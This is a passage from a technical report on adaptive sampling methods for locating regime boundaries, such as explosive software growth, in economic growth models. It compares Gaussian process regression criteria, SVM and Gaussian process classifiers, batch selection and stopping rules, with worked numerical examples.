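| 2 | Large, heavy-tailed | 4.8% | 4.0% | tMSE |
| 6 | Large, heavy-tailed | 5.3% | 4.0% | ICU |
| 1 | Varies across the space | 15.7% | 12.5% | cSUR |
| 2 | Varies across the space | 10.4% | 9.0% | tMSE |
| 6 | Varies across the space | 11.7% | 8.3% | ICU |

The Student-t surrogate had the lowest average error in 8 of the 12 combinations of function and noise, though its lead was often smaller than the variation between repeats. With six parameters, ICU was the best criterion in all four noise settings. With one or two parameters it had little advantage, and Lyu and colleagues recommend tMSE, which needs less computation.

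The weight in straddle matters less than its prominence in the theory suggests. In the two-parameter tests, none of the three weights tried (0.5, 1.96 and 10) was best throughout. With little noise, the ordinary surrogate's errors were 1.87%, 1.82% and 2.09% respectively. The paper suggests updating the weight as the runs accumulate, setting it to the interquartile range of the predictions divided by three times their average standard deviation, so that the two terms of the score stay at a similar size.

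Lyu and colleagues' applied test was a financial option whose holder must decide at regular dates whether to exercise it. The boundary separates prices at which exercising is best from prices at which waiting is best, and a better boundary gives a higher average payoff. With two assets, an ordinary surrogate gave an average payoff of 1.425 using 1,200 simulations at evenly spread points, and 1.425 to 1.431 using 240 simulations at adaptively chosen points. With three assets, 2,000 adaptive simulations did nearly as well as 4,000 evenly spread ones. Lyu and colleagues describe the reduction in simulations at low budgets as an order of magnitude, but these payoffs imply a reduction of about fivefold with two assets and twofold with three.

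Knowing the direction of an effect helped as much as a good criterion. In the two-asset test, rising prices always move the payoff in the same direction, and a surrogate constrained to respect this yielded 1.403 from 240 evenly spread simulations, compared with 1.211 for the ordinary one. In the example model, η likewise always rises with λ and falls with β. The share of chips that goes to experiments has no consistent effect, so a study that includes it should leave it unconstrained.

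### Runs with random outcomes

In a growth model with random events, the same parameters give different outputs each time. The noise variance τ² in the formulas handles this. Without noise, a run reduces the standard deviation at its own location to zero, but with noise the variance there only falls to

s² τ²/(τ² + s²)

The size of τ depends on how the researcher estimates η from a run. In Li and colleagues' model with improvements of 10%, the logarithm of the wait between improvements is linear in log A with slope −ε, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.28. Fitting this line to a run that ends when software has improved a hundredfold, after 48 improvements, gives an estimate of η with a standard deviation of 0.14. Continuing the run until software has improved a millionfold, after 145 improvements, reduces the standard deviation to 0.027.

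At candidate B, the shorter run would reduce the uncertainty from 0.08 to 0.07, and the longer run would reduce it to 0.026. Simulating three times as many improvements in one run cuts the noise by a factor of five, while three separate short runs cut it by a factor of only 1.7. The longer run does better because the slope is easier to measure over a longer stretch of growth, but this advantage depends on the power law holding over the whole stretch.

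Repeating runs is more useful when the output is a single event, such as a date. Averaging R repeats divides the noise variance by R and makes the noise closer to normal, which suits the ordinary surrogate. It also keeps the number of distinct points small, so the program has a smaller matrix to invert. In the option test, Lyu and colleagues found that the Student-t surrogate had little advantage once they averaged 15 or more repeats.

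Shared random draws, which helped bisection in the previous section, need care here because they make the errors of neighbouring runs similar, while the formulas above treat each run's noise as independent.

### Several runs at once

A research group with ten machines wants ten runs per round. The ten highest-scoring candidates are a poor choice because they tend to be close together. Suppose candidate E is a close neighbour of B with the same prediction and standard deviation, and their outputs have a correlation of 0.95. E has the second-highest score, but running B gives nearly all the information that running E would.

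The variance formula solves this, because it depends only on where the runs are. The program picks B, updates the standard deviations as if the run had finished, leaves the predictions unchanged, and scores the candidates again. The standard deviation at E falls from 0.08 to 0.025, and its straddle score falls from 0.11 to about zero. Another candidate, further along the boundary, has a prediction 0.06 from the threshold and a standard deviation of 0.07. It still scores 0.08, so the program runs it on the second machine. The program repeats this until every machine has a run.

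The shortcut is exact only for the standard deviations of an ordinary Gaussian process whose kernel stays fixed. With Student-t noise, the variance also depends on the outputs, so Lyu and colleagues use an approximation. Large batches also lose some of the benefit of adaptive sampling, since a surprising result from one run can't influence the choice of other runs in the same batch.

### Model structures as categories

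Some choices in a growth model are categorical rather than numerical. For example, research effort may depend on labour alone or on labour and computing, and deployment may be immediate or delayed. The simplest approach is to fit a separate surrogate for each combination of categories, but then a run under one combination doesn't improve the surrogates for the others.

In 2021, Xiao and colleagues proposed a kernel that shares information between categories. It is the sum of a kernel κ₀ that applies to all pairs of runs and a kernel κ_c that applies only to pairs in the same category c.

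Same category: κ₀(x, x′) + κ_c(x, x′)

Different categories: κ₀(x, x′)

If the shared and specific parts have the same variance, outputs at the same parameters under two structures have a correlation of 0.5, and a run under one structure removes a quarter of the variance under the other. If the shared part has nine times the variance of the specific part, the correlation is 0.9 and the run removes 81%. Maximum likelihood estimates these variances, and therefore how similar the structures are, from the runs.

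*Adaptive Design for Contour Estimation from Computer Experiments* (Shahrokhian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) combines this kernel with a new way to choose runs. The method splits the candidates into those whose confidence interval contains the threshold and those whose interval does not. It picks the candidate with the highest entropy from the first group and the plausible candidate with the largest standard deviation from the second, then runs whichever has the larger ratio of standard deviation to distance from the threshold. A minimum distance δ in the denominator stops the ratio from always favouring points on the predicted boundary. The method reduces both error and computing time. In one test, adding 12 runs took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, against about 1.5 seconds for entropy or expected improvement alone.

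They compared it with other criteria on three artificial functions and on measurements of how steadily a computer system transfers data. One of the other criteria was straddle with a weight of 2, which they adapted from optimisation. They measured the average prediction error close to the boundary over 50 repeats. The table shows three settings that span the range of results.

| Method | 1 numerical and 1 categorical input, 21 runs | 3 numerical and 3 categorical, 54 runs | Computer system, 150 runs |
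|---|---|---|---|
| Spread runs, no adaptation | 0.0562 | 0.0634 | 0.859 |
| Straddle, weight 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0705 | 0.689 |
| Contour expected improvement | 0.0030 | 0.0701 | 0.675 |
| Entropy | 0.0148 | 0.0503 | 0.670 |
| Two-group method | 0.0007 | 0.0486 | 0.645 |

Adaptive sampling reduced the error eightyfold on the simplest function. With three numerical and three categorical inputs, straddle and expected improvement did slightly worse than spreading out the runs. On the real data, the two-group method reduced the error by only 19% to 25%, depending on the threshold. Adaptive sampling can also do badly at first. With 12 runs on the simplest function, every adaptive method did worse at one of the four thresholds than spreading out the runs.

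The number of unknowns in the kernel may be part of the explanation, since every category has its own length-scale for each numerical input. For the computer system, with four numerical inputs and six categories, I count one average, five length-scale and variance terms for the shared part, and 25 for the specific parts. That makes 31 unknowns, and the first fit had 30 runs. A growth study with two or three structures and few numerical parameters would have less of this problem. Building in known theoretical differences between structures could also help. In the example model, for instance, with a weight of two thirds on computing, η is lower by exactly two thirds of λ, so no runs are needed to learn that difference.

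### Where the method breaks

The accuracy of the standard deviations depends on the kernel. In the two-run example, the standard deviation at r = 1 is 0.053 with a length-scale of 0.5, but it would be 0.17 with a length-scale of 0.25 and 0.014 with a length-scale of 1. Two runs aren't enough to show which length-scale is right, and the scores depend on it. If the length-scale is too long, the program classifies candidates with little evidence and stops exploring them. Lyu and colleagues restricted length-scales to between 0.3 and 2 times the width of each parameter's range to prevent extreme estimates.

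Even a well-estimated kernel can fail if the output changes faster in some regions than in others. Bingham and colleagues fitted a surrogate to 20 runs of a tidal-power simulator, all in flatter parts of the space. For the 21st run, the surrogate predicted 123.5 megawatts with a standard error of 5.67, but the simulator returned 159.7, which is 6.4 standard errors away. Refitting with the 21st run partly corrected this by increasing the standard errors away from the new point. In a growth model, dates and levels of software are likely to cause the same problem near a singularity, which is another reason to use η.

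Kinks violate the smoothness assumption. A surrogate fitted to the long-run elasticity in Tadepalli's model, for example, rounds off the corner of the explosive regime. It is better to fit one surrogate to the efficiency elasticity and another to the capability elasticity, and to combine them afterwards. If the two predictions are independent, the probability that both elasticities are positive is

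Φ(μ₁/s₁) × Φ(μ₂/s₂)

The boundary then keeps its corner.

Having many parameters makes the search harder, as it does with a grid. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) uses one acquisition function to look for the boundary over the whole space and another to refine it inside small regions around it. The edges of the parameter space also always look uncertain, because runs can lie on only one side of them. In one of Lyu and colleagues' two-parameter tests, tMSE and cSUR placed about 45% of their runs along the edges. In a growth study, the edges are often the least plausible parameter values, so multiplying each candidate's score by its prior probability density moves runs toward more plausible values. This works for scores that are never negative, such as tMSE, but not for straddle, because multiplying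 a negative score by a small density would raise it.

If an output jumps at the boundary, it never equals the threshold, so it is better to fit the surrogate to the regime labels. An example is the date of an event that happens in only one regime.

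## Choosing runs from regime labels alone

Some growth models have no smooth output for a surrogate to fit. Whitfill and Wu's model, in which research needs both compute and labour, is one of them if the elasticity of substitution σ is unknown. With the example model's exponents, a fixed amount of compute and equal weights on the two inputs, the long-run elasticity η is −1.01 for every σ below 1, −0.31 at σ = 1 and 0.39 for every σ above 1. The boundary between the regimes is at σ = 1, but η is never zero, so the level set η = 0 that a Gaussian process would be used to estimate doesn't exist.

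A decision inside the model can have the same effect. Suppose that investors double the hardware at month 12 if software has improved at least tenfold by then, and that the output is the level of software at month 18. In the example model, with β and the initial growth rate unchanged, software improves at least tenfold by month 12 if r is at least 1.196. The level of software at month 18 jumps from 56 times its starting level just below that value of r to 2,600 times just above it, and no value of r gives a thousandfold improvement.

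*Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, by Federico Betti, Eleni Chatzi and Paolo Tiso, avoids the problem by looking for the edge of the set of parameter values whose output is at or above the threshold. This edge exists even if no output equals the threshold, and a yes-or-no label for each run is enough to find it. If the program returns only a category, labels are all a researcher has.

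### Why regression misplaces the boundary

Regression draws a continuous curve through the outputs, so the curve has to cross the threshold somewhere between two runs on opposite sides of a jump. Where it crosses depends on the size of the outputs. In the σ example, a straight line from the last non-explosive run to the first explosive one always crosses zero 72% of the way along (1.01/1.40), wherever the jump is.

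In the investors' example, runs at r = 1.10 and r = 1.22 give 26-fold and 23,500-fold improvements. On a log scale, a straight line between these two points reaches a hundredfold improvement at r = 1.124 and a thousandfold one at r = 1.164. The true boundary is at r = 1.196 for both thresholds.

More runs shrink this error by narrowing the gap, but with several parameters the gap has to be narrow along the whole boundary. Gorodetsky and Marzouk (2014), in *Efficient Localization of Discontinuities in Complex Computational Simulations*, point out that almost all approximation methods lose efficiency when the output, or even just its slope, jumps. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel rounds off the jump and can overshoot on both sides of it. Fitting the kernel to such data also tends to shorten the length-scale, which makes predictions less certain even where the output is smooth.

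### A classifier with a decision function

A support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary from labels alone. Give each explosive run the label y = 1 and every other run y = −1. The SVM then builds a decision function

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ κ(xᵢ, x) + a₀

where the xᵢ are the parameter values of the runs, the aᵢ are weights of zero or more and a₀ is a constant. The kernel κ is usually the squared exponential with s₀ = 1 and length-scale ℓ, also called the Gaussian kernel. The sign of f predicts the regime, and the estimated boundary is where f = 0.

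Training fits a smooth f that should be at least 1 at the explosive runs and at most −1 at the others. Each run that breaks this rule adds a penalty of 1 − y f(x), so the SVM can leave a few runs on the wrong side if fitting them would bend the boundary too sharply. Unlike ordinary bisection, it therefore has some protection against wrong labels.

Two runs of the example model, at r = 0.90 (not explosive) and r = 1.386 (explosive), are enough for a calculation by hand. With ℓ = 0.5, the kernel between them is 0.624. Both weights are then 1/(1 − 0.624) = 2.66, a₀ is zero, and

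f(r) = 2.66 [κ(1.386, r) − κ(0.90, r)]

This is zero halfway between the runs, at r = 1.143, so the next run would go there, as in bisection. The elasticities from the same two runs give a threshold of 1.000, so reducing them to labels discards most of their information.

Runs with a weight above zero are called support vectors, and they usually lie close to the boundary. Most runs deep inside a regime have a weight of zero, and deleting one of them wouldn't change the boundary. Because only the support vectors contribute to f, f and its gradient are quick to compute. The size of f is a rough measure of confidence, and the margin is the region where |f| is below 1.

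The researcher must choose ℓ and the penalty weight, usually by checking how well the SVM predicts runs left out of training. If ℓ is too small, the boundary curves around individual runs, and if it is too large, the boundary smooths out real bends.

### The nearest candidates and their drawback

The simplest design, called margin sampling, generates a pool of candidates and runs the one with the smallest |f|. Tong and Koller (2001) gave this kind of rule a theoretical motivation in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*. A run on the estimated boundary rules out about half of the classifiers that agree with the labels so far, whichever label it returns.

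The argument applies to choosing one run at a time. In a batch of ten, neighbouring candidates are as redundant as they were for the Gaussian process, because they rule out nearly the same classifiers. *Representative Sampling for Text Classification using Support Vector Machines*, by Xu, Yu and colleagues, calls the method short-sighted for this reason.

Margin sampling also tends to choose runs that are close together. Every point on the estimated boundary scores zero, however many runs are nearby, so which candidates score closest to zero depends on how steeply f changes across the boundary. Suppose f is five times steeper across one half of the boundary than across the other. The strip where |f| is below 0.01, for example, is then five times wider along the flatter half and holds five times as many candidates, so on average more than eight of the ten chosen runs would go there.

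Choosing runs with small |f| can also leave errors uncorrected. If the first few runs miss a bend in the true boundary, the estimated boundary doesn't pass through it, so no candidate there has a small |f| and the SVM never gets the labels that would correct the estimate.

Xu and colleagues spread out the batch by clustering. They sort all candidates within the margin into as many groups as there are runs in the batch, then select the most central member of each group. They developed this method for text classification, where a person labels each document, but the calculation is the same for simulation runs. Betti and colleagues note that the method's accuracy eventually levels off, and that clustering works less well as the number of parameters rises.

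Another option combines closeness and diversity in a single score. For a Gaussian kernel and equal weights, the program minimises

½ |f(x)| + ½ maxⱼ κ(x, xⱼ)

where the maximum is over the runs already made or chosen. Say one candidate has |f| = 0.02 but is only 0.1 from an existing run, and another has |f| = 0.20 and is 0.8 from the nearest run. With ℓ = 0.5, their scores are 0.50 and 0.24, so the second candidate wins although it is ten times further from the boundary as f measures it. The method still chooses from a finite pool, which becomes sparse in many dimensions, and somebody has to choose the weights.

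Gorodetsky and Marzouk's program generates each candidate point rather than choosing it from a pool. It starts from a random point and moves it to the estimated boundary by minimising f². It keeps the point only if no existing run is closer than a set minimum distance and runs with both labels are nearby.

They also show how to label runs when nobody knows the right threshold. Their program first estimates the size of the jump from a few neighbouring runs. For three equally spaced runs with outputs y₀, y₁ and y₂, the simplest useful estimate is y₀ − 2y₁ + y₂. If the output is linear except for a jump between the last two runs, the slope cancels and only the jump remains. The program then compares each later run with two nearby runs, one on each side of the jump, and gives it the label of the one with the more similar output.

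This works if the output varies between neighbouring runs in the same regime by less than half the jump, measured on a log scale. In the investors' example, the jump is a factor of 47, so those outputs must be within a factor of about 7. They are below the boundary, but above it software rises so steeply with r that neighbouring runs have to be close together.

### Moving along the estimated boundary

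Betti and colleagues generate candidates by simulating a motion along the estimated boundary. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model at a few spread-out parameter values, label the runs and train an SVM. Rescale every parameter to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Define a potential energy U(x) = (w/2) f(x)², where w is a positive constant. It is zero on the estimated boundary and rises on both sides, like a valley whose floor follows the boundary.
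3. Place ten moving points, called chains, on the valley floor, each at a different spot.
4. Give each point a random momentum, follow its motion for ten small steps, record where it ends up, and repeat with a new momentum. After discarding the first 200 positions of each chain, keep the next 200, which gives 2,000 candidates.
5. Choose a batch of candidates that are far from each other and from all earlier runs.
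6. Run the model at those values, label the results, and return to training the SVM.

Step 4 is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution, here one proportional to e^(−U). The position x and momentum p follow the equations of a frictionless ball:

dx/dt = p

dp/dt = −w f(x) ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f points straight across the boundary, so the force only pushes the ball back towards the valley floor, and the ball keeps its momentum along the boundary.

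Suppose the boundary is the line x₁ = 0, f = 2x₁ near it, and w = 50, the value Betti and colleagues use. The force on x₁ is then −200x₁. A ball that starts on the line with momentum 0.5 across it and 0.8 along it swings at most 0.035 to either side. In one unit of time it travels 0.8 along the line, 40% of the width of the parameter range.

A computer follows this motion in finite steps, so the total energy drifts slightly. To correct for this, the method always accepts a new position if the energy has fallen, and accepts it with probability e^(−ΔH) if the energy has risen by ΔH. A rise of 0.1 gives about a 90% chance of acceptance. Points that reach the edge of the parameter range bounce back.

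The constant w controls how close the candidates are to the estimated boundary. At w = 50, most candidates have |f| below about 0.3. A smaller w spreads them further out, which helps when the first estimate of the boundary is poor. Betti and colleagues saw essentially no change in performance for values of w between 10 and 100.

In timing tests with two to ten parameters, generating all the candidates took about a minute in total as the study grew from 30 runs to 200 in batches of five. Five processors would cut this to about ten seconds. A minute is negligible if each run of the growth model takes several minutes, but it isn't worth adding for a model that runs in milliseconds, where a dense grid is simpler.

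### Measuring how good a boundary is

The experiments use two measures, which can disagree. The F1 score compares predicted with true labels on a large set of test points:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of explosive points the SVM labels correctly, FP is the number of other points it labels explosive, and FN is the number of explosive points it misses. If 4,000 of 10,000 test points are explosive, and the SVM finds 3,900 of them but wrongly labels 60 others explosive, F1 is 7,800/7,960 = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect score.

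The Hausdorff distance compares the boundaries themselves. It is the largest distance from any point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other, so it measures the worst error instead of the average one. Betti and colleagues divide it by the diagonal of the parameter space, which is 2.83 for two parameters between −1 and 1.

Suppose the estimated boundary misses only a narrow spike of the explosive regime, 0.1 wide at its base and 0.4 long, which covers 0.5% of the space. If half of the test points are explosive, this error lowers F1 only to 0.995, but the Hausdorff distance is about 0.14 of the diagonal. F1 is enough for a researcher who wants to know the probability of an explosion, at least if the test points follow the prior. Someone who wants to know whether a particular combination of parameters is safe also needs the Hausdorff distance.

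### Experiments with known boundaries

Betti and colleagues first tested the method on three curves in two dimensions. They repeated each test from 200 random starts of ten runs and computed F1 on 10,000 test points. The curves bend more and more sharply:

x₂ = 0.3 + 0.4 sin(πx₁)

x₂ = 0.3 + x₁ + 0.4 sin(2πx₁)

x₂ = 0.05 + x₁ + 0.3 sin(4πx₁)

On the first curve, with a budget of 100 runs added five at a time, every adaptive method ended with a high F1 score. Margin sampling lagged early on, and clustering had a larger Hausdorff distance than the methods that spread out their batches. The new method only slightly outperformed a version of margin sampling that takes candidates near the boundary from an ordinary pool and keeps a spread-out subset.

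On the second curve, with 150 runs added ten at a time, margin sampling and clustering had larger Hausdorff distances than random sampling, because they tended to miss whole sections of the boundary. The new method did best on both measures and varied least between starts.

The third curve has four full waves, which ten initial runs can't reveal. Random sampling was the best method on both measures early in the study. On Hausdorff distance, the only methods that later overtook it were those that spread out their batches, and the new method did best among them. Clustering had the best early F1 of the adaptive methods but a poor Hausdorff distance throughout. Betti and colleagues suggest a larger initial design if a researcher expects a complicated boundary.

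The growth models in earlier sections mostly have boundaries that are straight lines, gentle curves or corners, so the first curve is probably the closest comparison. For a study with two parameters, margin sampling with a spread-out batch should do almost as well as the new method and is easier to program.

Betti and colleagues then tested two to six parameters, placing the boundary where the last parameter equals the sum of the cubes of the others. With two or three parameters, the methods that spread out their batches did about equally well. With four or more, margin sampling with a spread-out batch became unstable and had difficulty reaching high F1 scores, and the new method's lead grew.

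A likely reason is that few candidates in an evenly spread pool lie near the boundary when there are six parameters. Spreading 2,000 candidates evenly gives a grid with about 45 values of each parameter in two dimensions, but fewer than four in six dimensions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo places all 2,000 candidates near the boundary.

The Langevin method also follows the gradient of f, but it moves points by random jolts instead of momentum. It used the same potential and batch selection as the new method, so comparing the two isolates the effect of how the points move. The Langevin method performed worse than the new method in higher dimensions. The force is nearly zero on the valley floor, so a Langevin chain wanders back and forth there, while momentum carries a point a long way in one direction.

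### Experiments with simulators

All of these test functions are smooth, and Betti and colleagues acknowledge that regression would solve them more efficiently. Their evidence for classification over regression comes from three physical and biological simulators, where they compared their classification method with straddle and with sampling at the most uncertain point. Both of these alternatives used a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel.

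| Simulator | Parameters | Initial runs and budget | Regression with straddle | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk rolling over two wells | 3 | 20, up to 250 | Good early, but never reached F1 = 0.97 | Methods with spread-out batches about equal |
| Genetic toggle switch | 4 | 30, up to 250 | Never reached F1 = 0.95 from any start | Only the new method reached 0.99 in more than a negligible share of starts |
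| Water from a broken dam | 4 | 30, up to 200 | Struggled to reach acceptable accuracy | New method needed the fewest runs |

In the first simulator, a disk rolls between two walls until friction stops it in one of two wells. The unknowns are the launch speed, the friction and how strongly the walls bounce the disk back. The regime is the well where the disk stops, so the output takes only two values, much like η in the σ example.

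The toggle switch is a pair of genes that suppress each other, and in the long run one of them dominates. Betti and colleagues varied four chemical parameters by 15% and labelled each run by the dominant gene. Small parameter changes can reverse the outcome, as they can in a growth model with two stable long-run states.

For the dam, the label records whether fast, shallow flow persists for more than 0.2 seconds behind a submerged hill. The output changes so steeply with the parameters that regression failed. Betti and colleagues averaged this test over 50 starts instead of 200 because the simulations take more computation.

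These results are strong evidence that classification beats regression when a model's output jumps, but weaker evidence for the new method. Its lead over other classification designs was small in the first simulator, and the paper doesn't compare it with Gaussian process classification. The method also assumes that repeated runs give identical results, so it doesn't cover models with random events.

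Another limitation that matters for growth models is that the chains explore the boundary the initial runs have already found, and nothing directs them toward a separate one. If all the initial runs in the earlier example of split chips lay near the two ends of the range, every label would be the same and the SVM could not fit a boundary. The initial runs therefore have to cover the whole range, and some later runs should go to empty regions regardless of what f predicts there.

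### Probabilities from labels

Gaussian process classification also learns from labels, but it returns a probability of each regime. Chen and Fuge (2017), in *Active Expansion Sampling for Learning Feasible Domains in an Unbounded Input Space*, describe the standard version. It places a Gaussian process on a hidden function z(x) and converts its value to a probability:

P(explosive) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

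The labels don't show the value of z, so the program approximates its distribution given the labels as normal, with mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x). The estimated boundary is where μ = 0, which is also where the probability of an explosion is 50%. If μ = 1 and s is tiny, that probability is 73%. If s is 2, averaging over the possible values of z gives about 65%, because greater uncertainty pulls the probability towards 50%.

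An SVM's decision function f doesn't give probabilities until the researcher fits a probability scale to it. In a region far from every run, f settles at the constant a₀, which may assign the whole region to one regime without any evidence. A Gaussian process classifier's probabilities return to 50% there instead.

Choosing the candidate whose probability is nearest 0.5 repeats the fault of margin sampling, since every point on the estimated boundary ties. The standard deviation breaks the tie. Chen and Fuge score a candidate by the probability that the prediction is wrong by more than a margin m:

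Φ(−(|μ(x)| + m)/s(x))

If two candidates on the estimated boundary have s = 0.2 and s = 0.8, their scores for m = 0.5 are 0.6% and 27%. The next run therefore goes to the second candidate, which is in the less explored part of the boundary.

*Multi-fidelity classification using Gaussian processes* (2019) similarly uses the variance to balance refining the boundary with exploring elsewhere. It also combines accurate, compute-intensive runs with many faster, less accurate ones, and selects only the accurate runs adaptively. For a growth model, the faster version could solve the same equations with coarse time steps.

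Chen and Fuge's method also handles parameters without obvious limits, such as λ in the example model. Simply maximising the score would send runs infinitely far away, where nothing is known. Their program first refines the known boundary until the remaining uncertainty is below a set level, then searches gradually outwards for other regions. This search would also help to find a separate explosive region if the budget lasts long enough.

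Researchers have used the approach on simulators whose behaviour changes abruptly. *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces* (2018) applies it to a model of heart cells. In a test with two inputs, ten rounds of adaptive sampling increased the classifier's certainty significantly more than random runs did. *Mapping of Microstructure Transitions during Rapid Alloy Solidification Using Bayesian-Guided Phase-Field Simulations* (2025) maps where a solidifying metal changes from a flat to a cellular growth front. Running simulations one at a time would have taken too long, so each round ran ten, chosen for high uncertainty and distance from one another.

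For a growth model with few parameters and a slow simulator, Gaussian process classification is a reasonable default because its standard deviation shows where the boundary is still poorly known. The SVM method is more attractive with four or more parameters or large batches of runs, though nobody has tested either method on a growth model.

### Labels or a signed response

Most of the growth models in this report don't need a classifier. If a run returns a smooth number that is positive in one regime and negative in the other, regression on that number takes fewer runs than classification. Changing the output can also turn a labelling problem back into a regression problem. In the investors' example, a researcher who knows about the rule can record software at month 12 instead of month 18, which gives a smooth output that passes ten at r = 1.196.

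| Growth model | Output near the boundary | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Basic power law | η passes smoothly through zero | Regression on η |
| Efficiency and capability with separate returns | Long-run η has a kink where the two ratios are equal | A separate regression for each elasticity |
| Compute and labour, with σ on both sides of 1 | Long-run η jumps from −1.01 to 0.39 | Labels, or a separate regression on each side of σ = 1 |
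| Investment or policy that responds to a milestone | Later output jumps | Regression on the milestone if it is known, otherwise labels |
| Two stable long-run states | Final output jumps from one state to the other | Labels |
| Program that returns only a category | No number | Labels |

A regime label can be wrong if the run is too short. In the third row, a finite simulation smooths out the jump. At σ = 1.1, η stays negative for the first 18 years, so a ten-year run gets the wrong label. A classifier trained on such labels would place the boundary too high, just as regression would.

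Changing the labelling rule is harder with a classifier than with regression. A surrogate for η can be used with any threshold, but an SVM has to be retrained on new labels, and its existing runs are concentrated along the old boundary. If the new threshold is close to the old one, Betti and colleagues suggest starting the new search from the old boundary.

A researcher can also use a classifier to separate the regimes and then fit a separate surrogate within each one, where the output is smooth. In the investors' example, one surrogate would predict software at month 18 without the extra hardware and another would predict it with the hardware, so neither would have to fit the jump.

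## Setting the budget, stopping and checking the boundary

If one run of the example model takes a millisecond, a grid of 1,370 combinations of λ and β takes less than two seconds, so a researcher has no reason to choose runs adaptively. Adaptive sampling is useful when runs are slow, when outcomes are random and runs must be repeated, or when many parameters are uncertain. Maljovec, Wang and colleagues describe the risk analysis of nuclear plants as a typical case, because the simulations are slow and have many inputs.

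### The break-even run time

Suppose a grid needs N_g runs and an adaptive design needs N_a runs to reach the same precision. Let t be the time one run takes, o the computing time needed to choose each adaptive run, and S the time the researcher spends writing and testing the sampling program. The adaptive design is faster if

N_a(t + o) + S < N_g t

which means that

t > (S + N_a o)/(N_g − N_a)

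In Chen and Fuge's tests, choosing 350 runs took between 42 and 97 seconds, or 0.12 to 0.28 seconds per run. At the upper figure, if 100 adaptive runs locate the boundary in λ and β as accurately as the 1,370-run grid, the adaptive design takes less computing time once each model run takes more than 0.02 seconds. If the program takes four hours to write and test, the break-even point rises to 11 seconds per run.

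Randomness in the model lowers the break-even time. If every parameter combination needs 20 repeats, the grid takes 27,400 runs and the adaptive design takes 2,000, so the break-even time falls to 0.6 seconds. Extra parameters also lower it, because a third parameter with ten values makes the grid ten times as large.

With parallel computing, runs must be longer before the adaptive design saves time overall. On 100 processors, the grid finishes in 14 rounds, while the adaptive design needs 10 rounds if it chooses ten runs at a time. Saving four rounds makes up for four hours of programming only if each run takes at least about an hour. The adaptive design still uses far less processor time, which saves money if that time is billed.

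### Parameter ranges

Ranges that are too narrow lower accuracy more than ranges that are too wide. Chen and Fuge tested this by giving straddle 350 runs to find three separate regions of a two-parameter function. Its F1 score, averaged over 100 repeats, was 0.82 when the ranges fitted closely around the regions. Doubling the area lowered the score to 0.71 because many runs went to empty space. Cutting the original area to a third left parts of the regions outside and lowered the score to 0.34. Chen and Fuge's own method, which needs no fixed ranges, averaged 0.90.

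Before the first run, it helps to rescale parameters that have no natural upper limit. The elasticity of substitution σ can be any positive number, but σ/(1 + σ) lies between 0 and 1, with the threshold σ = 1 at the midpoint. A logarithmic scale is useful for growth rates that vary by a factor of ten or more.

During the study, the surrogate's predictions along the edges of the sampled region show whether the boundary leaves it. This is not a problem by itself, since the line λ = β leaves any rectangle. The researcher has to judge whether values beyond that edge are plausible. If they are, the simplest remedy is to extend that parameter's range by about a length-scale, make a few runs in the new strip and keep all the old runs.

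If all the initial runs have the same label, the boundary may lie outside the range or enclose a region too small for the sample to hit. If the elasticity η is positive in every run but falls steadily as λ falls, the researcher should extend the range of λ downwards.

### The initial sample

Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning*, take a rule for the size of a spread-out sample from an earlier planning study. For n runs and d parameters, it defines a density

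J = n^(1/d)

which is roughly the number of different values the sample covers per parameter. J should be at least 1.5 to 3. With J = 3, two parameters need 9 runs and three need 27, but six need 729, so a study with many parameters has to accept a lower density. With J = 1.5, six parameters need only 12 runs. Betti and colleagues' initial samples had densities of 3.2 for two parameters, 2.7 for three and 2.3 for four, and used 8% to 15% of the budget in most of their tests.

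Another way to choose the sample size is to decide how small a region the sample should detect. If a separate explosive region fills a share v of the parameter space, n random runs all miss it with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, n has to be about 3/v. A region that fills a tenth of the space needs 29 runs, and one that fills a hundredth needs 299. A Latin hypercube usually does slightly better, but not enough to change the order of magnitude.

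### Runs kept for exploration

Acquisition functions send most later runs to the parts of the boundary already found. In Chen and Fuge's tests, another method with fixed ranges sometimes failed to find all three regions, even when the ranges fitted closely. Growth models can have this problem too. In one model, where a developer splits chips between experiments and artificial researchers, the boundary has two separate pieces, at 9% and 91% of chips going to experiments.

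Reserving some of the later runs for unexplored areas reduces the risk. The table assumes a budget of 200 runs, with the first 30 as the initial sample, and treats all spread-out runs as random draws.

| Share of later runs kept for exploration | Spread-out runs in total | Smallest region with a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 9.5% of the space |
| 10% | 47 | 6.2% |
| 20% | 64 | 4.6% |
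| 50% | 115 | 2.6% |

Reserving a fifth of the runs to search away from the known boundary halves the size of the smallest region that the study can be expected to find, but it leaves the remaining runs a quarter further apart along that boundary. This seems a sensible default for a model whose regimes nobody has mapped. If algebra shows that there is only one boundary, no runs need to be reserved.

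An exploratory run should go to a random point or to the candidate furthest from all earlier runs, whatever the surrogate predicts there. If the run contradicts a label that the surrogate predicted confidently, there is probably a bend in the boundary or a separate region nearby, and the next few runs should be close to that point.

Chen and Fuge's program explores only between its refining stages, so if the budget runs out early, it may have mapped one region well and others not at all.

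### Batch size

A batch should be no larger than the number of runs the machines can do at once, and small enough to allow about ten rounds, so that earlier results can guide later choices. With 100 adaptive runs of an hour each, batches of ten finish in ten hours. Batches of 50 finish in two hours, but half of the runs are then chosen using only the initial sample. Smaller batches make most sense at the start, when each result can still move the estimated boundary a long way.

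Fixed batches have another problem with growth models, whose runs differ in length. With a horizon of 120 months, the example model's explosive run stops at month 17, while a run just below the threshold continues to month 120. If computing time is proportional to simulated time, the machine with the explosive run is idle for 86% of the round. It is better to start a new run whenever a machine becomes free, counting unfinished runs as complete when updating the standard deviations.

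### When to stop

A stopping rule should refer to the position of the boundary, since that is what the study is trying to measure. If the surrogate models η, an error in η shifts the boundary by that error divided by the slope of η. The search can therefore stop when

1.96 s(x)/|∇μ(x)| ≤ δ

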